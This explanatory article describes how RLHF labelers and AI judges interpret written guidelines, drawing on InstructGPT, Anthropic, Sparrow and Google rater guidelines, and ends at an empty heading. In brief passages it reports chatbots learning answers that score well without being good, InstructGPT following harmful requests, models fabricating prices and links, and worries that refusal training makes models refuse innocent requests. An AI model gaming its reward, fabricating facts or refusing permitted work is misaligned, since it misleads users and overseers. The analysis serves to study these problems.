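# How human labelers turned written guidelines into labels, and what changed when AI judges took over

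## From written guideline to training signal

Companies that build search engines and chatbots pay people to judge what those systems produce. Chatbot developers usually call these people labelers or annotators, and search companies call them raters. They follow a written guideline, which explains what makes an answer or a search result good, and produce labels. A label either scores one output or picks the best of two or more. Search companies use the labels mainly to test whether a planned change improves the engine. Chatbot developers use them to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that labelers preferred. Since about 2022, developers have also given written instructions to a language model, called an AI judge, and used its verdicts as labels.

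A written guideline cannot cover every case, so whoever applies it has to interpret it. Some wrong labels come from inattention and others from an unintended reading of the guideline. The unintended readings do more damage later.

### The path of one label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the guideline themselves and revised it during the project where it was confusing or inconsistent. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to assess. The soft cutoffs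 were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Trusted judgments like the researchers', which a project uses to check its labelers, are called gold labels. Once hired, labelers were trained and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Screening of this kind assumes that the researchers' answer is right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the extension model, in which labelers extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. By contrast, Coyne recounts that the researchers on an early Anthropic project declined to define "helpful" and "harmless" and let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. When a team deliberately leaves a word open like this, labelers can't misread it, because the team intended no particular meaning.

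InstructGPT's labelers saw a user's prompt with four to nine answers, scored each answer from 1 to 7, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. All the comparisons from one ranking reflect one person's reading of one prompt, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent, the model overfitted.

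*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of one labeler's choice from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

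A developer cannot ask a person about every answer that a chatbot produces in training, so the next step is a stand-in for the labeler. Engineers take a language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. This is the reward model. They assume that the probability of a labeler preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores (statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model), and they fit the scores by minimizing, over all the recorded choices,

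$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap into a probability, and the loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice the labeler made. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly where the reward model has the order wrong. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

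Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned only the habits of particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on, so most of what they learned was common to the labelers. The test can't distinguish a shared understanding of what the guidelines' writers meant from a shared misreading, because either would produce this result.

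In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labels anything at this stage. The chatbot might learn to write answers that score well but aren't good, so the developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The chatbot is never trained on the guideline directly, so the guideline affects it only through the labels.

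### Search ratings and AI judges

Google combines its search raters' judgments to evaluate proposed changes to the search engine, and the ratings do not directly set the rank of any page. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, explains that raters see two pages of results for each of perhaps a few hundred sampled queries, one from the current engine and one from the proposed version. The more than 10,000 raters must first study a guideline of over 160 pages and pass a test on it. In 2019 Google ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments, and made about 3,600 changes. If raters misread the guideline, they distort a measurement that Google can check against other evidence, such as live tests on users, whereas in RLHF the same misreading becomes part of the goal the chatbot is trained toward.

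An AI judge replaces the human labeler in comparing answers, and the rest of the RLHF process can stay the same. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to the answers. Coyne reports that in initial studies, training on AI labels matched or beat RLHF on benchmarks and cost much less. The principles are usually more specific than an instruction to avoid harm, so they convey more of what the designers want. But the model still has to interpret the words, and according to Coyne it relies on its pretraining text to do so. An AI judge ordinarily can't ask the researchers when it is unsure, as InstructGPT's labelers could, because it has only its prompt.

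People still take part in the process. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) described agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. Several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compared these workers to Google's raters. If some contractors use AI without being caught, some labels recorded as human were produced by AI.

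### Measuring agreement

Gold labels are expensive, so most projects check labelers against each other. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data. But labelers can also agree by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes two observers who agree on 80% of items although one answers "no" every time.

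Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the agreement rate and p_e the rate to expect from two people who choose independently, each with their usual mix of answers, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two labelers who agree on 76% of pairs can have different kappas depending on how often each picks the longer answer. If each picks it half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is 0.26/0.50 = 0.52. If each picks it 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa drops to 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. On a commonly used scale, 0.52 counts as moderate agreement and 0.25 as fair.

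Kappa shrinks when one answer is rare, even if the labelers are just as accurate as before. So the 0.25 might reflect two people with a lazy preference for length, or a batch in which the longer answer really was better four times out of five. Neither statistic measures correctness. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with labeling experience for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). They stress that labelers may agree with one another while all of them misinterpret the concept. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2023) compares this to measuring height with bathroom scales, where taking more readings gives a steadier number but still measures weight.

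### Slips and interpretive failures

A slip is a mistake in carrying out a judgment, such as clicking A when the labeler meant B. An interpretive failure is a label that departs from the guideline's intended meaning because of how the labeler read the text. The two can look alike on a single item but behave differently over many items, as Reidsma and Carletta showed with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They created 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels in the way a human coder might, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items.

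When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned. It scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was often right where the simulated coder had made an error. When the coder instead overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy was then higher than its real accuracy, because the test labels also overused that label. Where the underlying pattern was weak, this could happen with kappa above 0.8, a level that the field widely took as a guarantee of sound data.

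In RLHF, even a slight bias shared by some labelers can carry over into the reward model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a case where one label in five comes from people whose preference for some type of answer has shifted by 15 percentage points. The preference between two evenly matched answers then moves from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the favored answer higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the shifted preference more precise but doesn't remove the shift. At the theoretical optimum of the last training step, the odds of the favored answer over the other grow by a factor of e^(0.12/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that would be a factor of about 400. Real training may fall far short of this optimum,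 so the figure isn't a forecast, but it does show the direction in which the bias pushes the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that psychological strain shifts labelers' preferences, but they offer no direct evidence for this. The arithmetic applies to any bias that labelers share, including one caused by a common misreading of the guideline.

### Seven kinds of interpretive failure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a limping dog. One answer gives a dose in a single line, and the other is a long warning that the drug can poison dogs. A labeler could make seven kinds of mistakes on this pair or others like it.

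| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The guideline is silent on the case | It covers harm to people and never mentions animals |
| Conflict | Two instructions point to different labels, and nothing settles which prevails | "Do what the user asks" favors the dose, "avoid harm" the warning |
| Vague term | A word in the guideline allows several readings | One labeler takes "helpful" as answering the question, another as getting the dog well |
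| Shortcut | An easily checked feature replaces the quality asked for | The labeler picks the longer answer without checking its facts |
| Personal standard | The labeler applies a private rule | A dog owner marks down every answer that fails to mention a vet |
| Drift over time | The same labeler's reading changes | An answer that passed in the first week fails in the sixth |
| Conformity | The labeler guesses the expected answer | She thinks the dose more useful but picks the warning, because checkers seem to like caution |

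Gaps, conflicts and vague terms are problems in the guideline's text, and its writers can often fix them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats imprecise instructions and missed edge cases as design flaws that clearer wording can fix. But vagueness can involve more than a missing definition. Coyne points out that a labeler told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own understanding of the words.

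The other four arise in the labeler, and they are harder to tell apart. Harvey and colleagues class judging by keywords as an error, together with mistakes from fatigue. For training purposes, keyword judging belongs in a separate category, because it leaves a pattern that the reward model can learn, and fatigue mostly does not. Length is also hard to classify, because one labeler can use it as a shortcut while another has a real preference about it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that RLHF labels favor long answers in aggregate, while individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

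Reviewers' personal standards can differ widely even under a detailed rubric, meaning a guideline broken into separate criteria. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI job interviewer. Two reviewers who scored the same batches by the same rubric differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the interviewer's total improvement of 0.53 over five months. The raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined. Opposite tastes may not cancel out even in a large pool of reviewers. In initial experiments reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format.

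Drift isn't always caused by carelessness. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people who had to grade outputs before they could state their criteria, and who then reinterpreted those criteria as they graded more. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), an AI judge that changes during training could drift in a similar way even if its rubric stays the same. The survey proposes a measure for this drift, but it has not yet been tested empirically.

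Conformity is the hardest of the seven to define because, under the extension model, labelers are supposed to guess what the designers would say. It becomes a failure when they aim for something other than what the designers meant, such as the answer most colleagues will give. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of the people who produced them, even when an ambiguous task was the more likely cause. Labelers who expect this treatment have good reason to guess the majority's answer, and each guess that matches it raises the agreement rate.

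## What the early RLHF labeling instructions said

The researchers on OpenAI's summarization project told labelers what they wanted, so these labelers had less reason than most to guess. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that they wanted a model whose summaries would be as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Their approach is an explicit example of Coyne's extension model.

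For each Reddit post, the labelers saw two short summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better than the other.

### Six dimensions of a good summary

Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers six dimensions to consider. *Essence* meant that the summary represented the post well, *clarity* that a reader could follow it easily, *accuracy* that it contained the same information as the post, and *purpose* that it tried to do what the post did, such as ask for advice. The last two were *conciseness* and *style*. The researchers generally gave more weight to dimensions earlier in the list, but wrote that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Labelers would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

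A new labeler with only this text would soon get stuck. Clarity ranks above accuracy, so a readable summary with a small error can presumably beat a clumsy one without errors, but the published excerpt doesn't specify how small the error has to be. To judge accuracy, labelers had to ask whether the summary contained "the same information as the longer post". No summary does, and a careful reader could take the question as a test of completeness. The researchers avoided this problem in separate instructions for scoring summaries from 1 to 7, where accuracy meant that the facts in the summary matched the post, and omissions counted under a separate criterion, coverage.

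The scoring rubric was fairly precise but had a gap. A summary that stated anything absent from the post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy, while a 7 required no incorrect statements and no misleading implications. It was unclear when to give a 6, though perhaps it suited a summary that contained only true statements but still misled. The researchers added a bracketed note that sent confused labelers to the FAQ, which they had built from questions asked by the first small group of labelers.

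When labelers scored summaries of news articles, the researchers also told them to give less weight to how well the sentences flowed, because the human-written summaries in that dataset were originally bullet points.

### Teaching what the text left out

Labelers learned most of the task outside the written instructions. The researchers first made many comparisons themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting any instructions. Later recruits were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. When comparing some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

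During the main work, 10% to 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the labelers involved. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room and during office hours, and a researcher occasionally discussed disagreements with one of them on a video call.

Someone who has read the original post may not notice that a summary of it is ambiguous, however clarity is defined. Labelers therefore read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". One post in the paper comes from a young man about to go on his first ever date, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. The human-written summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which would probably make someone who hasn't read the post picture a man dating again after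 a breakup.

The six dimensions were only part of the guideline that labelers followed. The rest was in explained examples and conversations, and nobody can recover it from the published text. The researchers needed the conversations too. They agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, far more than on the others, though people who have just settled a question together tend to give the same answer.

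Feedback of this kind also passes on the researchers' own habits. Stiennon and colleagues admit that the trade-off between a summary's length and its coverage involves "an arbitrary decision". If the researchers preferred fuller summaries, labelers who wanted to keep the job had to learn to prefer them too. The researchers checked for drift by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and they found that the labelers' preferences stayed roughly constant. This check would not detect a preference that labelers acquired in training and then kept.

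### InstructGPT's three criteria and one exception

Ouyang and colleagues' instructions were harder to write because InstructGPT's users requested tasks ranging from writing stories to classifying text. For the final evaluation, they instructed labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave a definition and examples for each term.

A *helpful* output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, without rambling or assuming that "football" means the American game. The researchers used two examples to warn against invented context. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output shouldn't make up an excuse for missing a meeting. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, the output can make up whatever it needs. Most people would see the difference, but they would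 have to work out the principle from the examples.

A *truthful* output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the premise. Answering that the matter is "not totally clear" counts as a failure.

The instructions defined a *harmless* output as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment, or institutions that people depend on. Labelers had to mark down bad real-world advice, so they could reasonably count a wrong drug dose twice, as untruthful and as harmful. They also had to mark down violent or sexual content "if it's not asked for", which implies that such content was acceptable when the user asked for it.

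For cases where the criteria pulled apart, the researchers wrote a rule. On most tasks, the more truthful and harmless output should win. The more helpful output wins only if

- it is much more helpful,
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and
- the task doesn't belong to a "high stakes domain", for which the examples were loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice, followed by "etc."

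When two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, labelers had to judge which was more likely to harm an end user, and record a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. The excerpt ends with a note that these trade-offs can be challenging and that labelers should use their best judgment.

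### A cover letter with one wrong date

Suppose a user pastes in notes about her career and asks for a cover letter for a job as a hotel receptionist. The first output is an excellent letter that connects her experience to the advertisement, but it gives the start year of her last job as 2018 instead of 2019, the year in her notes. The second is four generic but correct sentences. By default, labelers should prefer the second. Whether the exception applies depends on three phrases, and careful labelers can disagree about each.

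| Phrase | Reading that favors the excellent letter | Reading that favors the thin letter |
|---|---|---|
| "Much more helpful" | She can send it after one correction, and the other needs rewriting | Both are drafts that she has to check and edit, so the difference is moderate |
| "Slightly less truthful" | One digit is wrong in a whole page | The year is one of the few facts an employer will verify |
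| "High stakes" | This is everyday help with writing, like an email | A job application affects her income, much as a loan application would |

Both labelers read the instructions carefully. The researchers gave a rule for conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness, but it relies on words of degree, which the two labelers interpret differently.

Labelers agree even less often when a guideline joins three vague conditions with "and". Suppose, using invented numbers, that every labeler reads each condition in the excellent letter's favor with probability 0.8, independently of the other two. Two labelers then agree on any one condition 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. But a labeler chooses the letter only after reading all three conditions in its favor, which happens with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, so two labelers give the same final label only about half the time. Real readings probably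 aren't independent, because someone who admires the letter will also tend to see its error as small. If a single overall impression decided all three conditions, agreement would return to 68%, but the labeler would be answering one question instead of three.

The customer-assistant test doesn't help much here. A labeler who proofreads everything would prefer the excellent letter and fix the date, while one who would send the letter right away would prefer the thin one. The test has labelers judge by what they would want instead of what the user would want, which lets in the personal standards that a guideline is supposed to keep out.

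### One order for training, another for evaluation

While labelers produced InstructGPT's training data, the researchers had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, rather than apply the three-condition rule. In the final evaluation, the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training order fairly clearly favors the excellent cover letter.

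The difference arose because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues weren't ready to decide which ones, so they left that to later work. Risks vary by application, so developers would probably want to set the threshold for refusal themselves. A model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

The finished model behaved much as one would expect from the training order. The researchers thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed the user's instruction even when this could cause harm. When they asked it for maximally biased text, its output was more toxic than that of a GPT-3 model of the same size. They didn't report training a second model on labels made under the opposite order, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior came from the instructions. They called for more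 study of how different instructions affect labels and models.

The same team of contractors produced the training data and carried out the main evaluations. Labelers who had spent months putting helpfulness first then had to put it last. Any who kept some of the old habit would have given evaluation labels that departed from the new instructions, without anyone noticing.

The researchers traced a probable effect of one instruction, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers suspected that labelers had tended to reward outputs that hedged and that the reward model had learned this preference.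 If so, this was clearly a shortcut, since cautious wording is much easier to spot than well-judged uncertainty. The Clinton example in the evaluation instructions shows this sort of hedge as a fault, but it is only one example on one topic.

### The label that the researchers dropped

Earlier in the project, labelers had also marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Insulting text that does damage in a public chatbot could be useful to someone training a filter for insults, and labelers couldn't see where a prompt had come from or where the answer would go. Labelers instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

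The researchers had recognized that labelers lacked the information to judge harm and removed the question from one part of the form, but labelers still had to speculate about harm in other parts. They answered a yes-or-no question about whether the output gave harmful advice, and when ranking two faulty outputs, they had to decide which was more likely to hurt an end user.

A separate page of instructions, for judging how a model continued rude or violent sentences, is inconsistent about the scale for scoring how naturally each continuation followed. The introduction gives a scale from 0 to 2, but the definitions run from 1 to 7. In a later example, a score of 2 counts as plausible, although 1 on the printed scale means "not at all plausible". Someone probably changed the scale and missed two places. The ranking rule on the same page is much easier to follow than the three conditions. If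 all the continuations are plausible, labelers rank them by toxicity first.

### Anthropic's two separate questions

In its early project, Anthropic intended crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, as Coyne says, but Coyne's account omits some of the written instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reprints fairly detailed advice for the helpfulness task in an appendix. According to this advice, crowdworkers should never reward made-up facts, websites or statistics, or a model that pretended to be a person. They should prefer a model that was polite, suitably humble and free of chatter, and that refused highly inappropriate requests.

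In one worked example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The researchers called an exact price of $317 a terrible response, because the model had no access to the price. They praised an answer that acknowledged this, recommended a search engine and estimated a few hundred dollars. They considered an answer stating only that the model couldn't search the internet good but less helpful.

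Bai and colleagues had warned crowdworkers that the model would often fabricate websites and that they should view any link with great suspicion, yet crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. They did not necessarily misunderstand the advice. The detailed version was on a separate page that they reached through a link, and some may never have opened it. Others may have understood the advice but not bothered to click the links in the answers. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking anyway, although the page asked for it.

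The researchers ran a Slack channel where their most regular workers, about 30 people, discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, the researchers posted suggestions there, including one to treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. Workers who followed this suggestion would count even a confidently wrong answer about cooking pasta as harmful. A second, larger group, who mainly did harmlessness tasks, was not in the channel and presumably kept using "harmful" in its ordinary sense. The two groups could therefore give opposite labels to the same pair of answers, and both could reasonably claim to be following instructions.

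Bai and colleagues' design had a clear advantage over InstructGPT's because it collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so no crowdworker had to weigh help against harm. In one task, people asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* answer, which the researchers used as the rejected one. The conflict reappeared in training. A reward model trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, so the researchers had to mix the two sets of data, and the trade-off then depended on the mixture instead of a rule for labelers. The researchers also acknowledged another drawback of having people choose the worse answer. The conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained many examples of bad behavior to avoid but was less suited to teaching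 good behavior.

The researchers also gave up on the usual quality checks. In open-ended conversations every worker sees different answers, so a fixed set of gold labels was hard to use. When crowdworkers reviewed each other's choices, those who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores. The researchers instead selected workers by how well they wrote, hoping that good writers would also be good judges.

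### Sparrow's single rules

DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence with Google Search. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", each short enough for a labeler to understand without reading the others. In each conversation, a labeler saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded ratings of "unsure", the middle option.

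In the previous section's example, a user wants to give ibuprofen to a limping dog. One of Sparrow's rules was to address the user's query clearly, and another was to offer no medical advice and suggest a doctor instead. The one-line dose follows the first rule and probably breaks the second, and the long warning does the reverse. InstructGPT's labelers would have had to decide which mattered more, while Sparrow's would have judged each rule separately, so both labels could be correct.

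Labelers did compare whole answers in a separate task, where they picked the best of several without looking at the rules. The engineers then combined the two kinds of judgment in the reward for training:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}$$

The first term is the predicted preference of labelers, the second is the average of the predicted scores on the n rules, and the penalties are for length and faulty formatting. The researchers put the scores on a common scale before adding them. Because the terms are added, a high enough predicted preference can make up for a broken rule. The engineers set the trade-off between usefulness and following the rules once for all conversations, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to decide it each time.

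Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules were better than a general one. Labelers had 1,078 conversations with the model. In about half, they tried to make it break a specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against any harmful statement, and their instructions listed the specific harms as examples. Other labelers then judged all the conversations against both kinds of rule. They agreed more about whether the model had broken any specific rule (0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) than about whether it had broken the general one (0.37).

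The test also suggests that printing an instruction isn't enough to make people apply it, at least when it is one item among many. Labelers with the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though the list in front of them included the rule against it. They found such advice much more often when that was their only rule.

Specific rules also had drawbacks. At least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered, such as the disclosure of dangerous information, so a labeler who judged only by the specific rules would not have flagged them. A short rule can also be vague. Agreement was low on the rule against microaggressions, which asked labelers to identify statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways". The ban on medical advice had an exception for general questions about biology and medicine, which might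 or might not cover a question about a dose for a dog.

Sparrow's labelers first practiced on 5 to 10 tasks written by the researchers, and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each one. For judging rules and comparing answers, the researchers then used data only from people who got at least 75% of a set of clear-cut examples right. This taught labelers how the researchers meant the instructions to be read, much as OpenAI's paid training had. One weakness was that the person who had just tried to make Sparrow break a rule also reported whether it had, and may have been inclined to claim success.

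### What laboratories have disclosed since

These texts record how three laboratories worked between 2020 and 2022, with models far weaker than today's, and we can't infer from them what labelers read in 2026.

OpenAI kept publishing some of its guidance for a while. In early 2023, it published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* to clarify how it shaped ChatGPT's behavior. A published extract from the fine-tuning guidelines, cataloged as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, covered requests for inappropriate content and "culture war" topics. The following year, the company released the first Model Spec, a long public description of how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended to use the document as a guideline for researchers and the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, and planned to explore how far models could learn from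 the text directly.

The later versions resolve conflicts differently from the InstructGPT instructions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. A user can override the default policy against abuse by asking the model to roast him, but no user can override the limits on helping with a bomb. Readers then don't have to weigh "much more" against "slightly less" when the two instructions have different levels. For gray areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and pairs of good and bad answers, which it describes as aids for "models (and humans)". In one pair, about a business plan for a tobacco company, the bad answer opens by demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI also says that one reason it revises the text is ambiguity, where reasonable readings lead to different behavior.

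The *Model Spec* describes the behavior OpenAI wants, but a labeler also needs to know how to score two answers that both fall short of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may not include every detail, and in 2026 OpenAI added that it doesn't cover the whole training process or every internal policy distinction. An outsider therefore can't tell how closely the instructions for labelers follow the public text.

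AI companies seem to disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they reveal, including the instructions they give to people who produce training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which revised many of its questions and added new companies between the two years. The score also averages many topics, so companies may not have become more secretive about labeling instructions in particular.

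Researchers have since reused the old instructions as prompts for AI judges. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adapted its prompt for judging summaries from the instructions Stiennon and colleagues wrote for human labelers. Its prompt for judging harm resembles Anthropic's advice to crowdworkers almost phrase by phrase. The judge should consider the response "carefully", use its "overall judgement", and remember what "the most important part of the task" is. The judge has to answer yes or no, without the "unsure" option that Sparrow's labelers had.

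## What Google's search rater guidelines ask of raters

Google still publishes the full guidelines for its search raters. The edition in force in 2026, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), has 182 pages. Raters use it to score results on two scales. *Page Quality* measures how well a web page achieves its purpose, and *Needs Met* measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query.

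Google's raters must represent the people of their "locale", a language and region such as English (US), and set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics. They must not settle a borderline case by asking which answer they would rather receive, as InstructGPT's labelers could. A rater who understands the whole guideline can therefore still give a wrong rating by misjudging what people in the locale want.

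### Page Quality

In a Page Quality task, the rater gets a web address and no query. She first works out the page's purpose and rates the page Lowest if that purpose is harmful or deceptive, or if the page could harm people or society, is untrustworthy or is spam. Otherwise, she goes on to judge how well the page achieves its purpose. Google says the check for harm overrides everything else, including the author's expertise, so raters don't have to weigh harm against helpfulness as InstructGPT's labelers did. But Google describes harm as harm to people, so a page that gives a dangerous ibuprofen dose for dogs doesn't clearly fail the check, although a rater could still rate it Lowest as untrustworthy.

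The scale has five levels. Raters can also choose the half-steps between them, which makes nine ratings in all.

| Rating | Standard | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Harmful, untrustworthy or spam | A list of chicken recipes that is really a list of ads |
| Low | Lacks something important for its purpose | An apple pie recipe that doesn't explain how to make the crust |
| Medium | Achieves its purpose, but nothing special | A short cake recipe for children |
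| High | Achieves its purpose well | A funny video guide to cats by two engineers who know cats well |
| Highest | Achieves its purpose very well | A cookie recipe whose author documented her many experiments |

For most pages, raters judge the content by the effort, originality and skill that went into it. On informational pages, they also check accuracy.

The instructions for Low and Medium ratings conflict. Google tells raters that a single Low attribute is enough for a Low rating, but also that a page with real strengths and one sign of Low quality can be Medium. Ads that significantly distract from the content should make a page Low. Yet one example, a forum thread about washing ballet shoes, has such ads and gets Medium because the dancers who post there know the subject. Google explains, "This is not a beauty contest!" A rater could find support in the guidelines for giving a similar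 page either rating.

When raters are unsure between two ratings, Google advises them to choose the lower one, or the middle one if they are unsure among three, and move on. Two raters torn between Low and Medium will then both choose Low, so they agree without having worked out what the text means. The rule also lowers the ratings of doubtful pages as a group.

### Trust and high-stakes topics

Google judges whether a source is trustworthy by four standards, abbreviated to E-E-A-T: experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. *Experience* is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review. *Expertise* is knowledge or skill, such as an electrician's. *Authoritativeness* means being known as a go-to source, as a government passport office is for passport renewals. *Trust* matters most, and covers whether the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. The other three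 are evidence of trust but can't replace it, so a scammer has low E-E-A-T even if very experienced. Google requires raters to research the reputation of the site or author in every Page Quality task, and advises them to look for sources the site's owner didn't write.

The standards are higher for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, a weather forecast might, and music award winners probably don't. Few raters would work out from these two questions alone that the Flat Earth Society's homepage is also YMYL. Google classes it that way because claims about a flat earth undermine trust in scientific institutions, including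 the agency that warns of dangerous weather.

It is also hard to tell who is qualified to write about these topics. Facts and advice should come from experts, but anyone can share experience. In Google's examples, a page on how long the flu lasts gets Low because there is no evidence that its author has medical expertise, while a page where non-experts answer the question of how long most cancer patients live gets Highest. Google explains that they described how long their own loved ones lived and weren't giving medical advice. But elsewhere Google lists life expectancy under different liver cancer treatments as information best left to experts. The examples are compatible only if the rater can tell whether visitors to a page want statistics or other families' stories.

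### A side-by-side task

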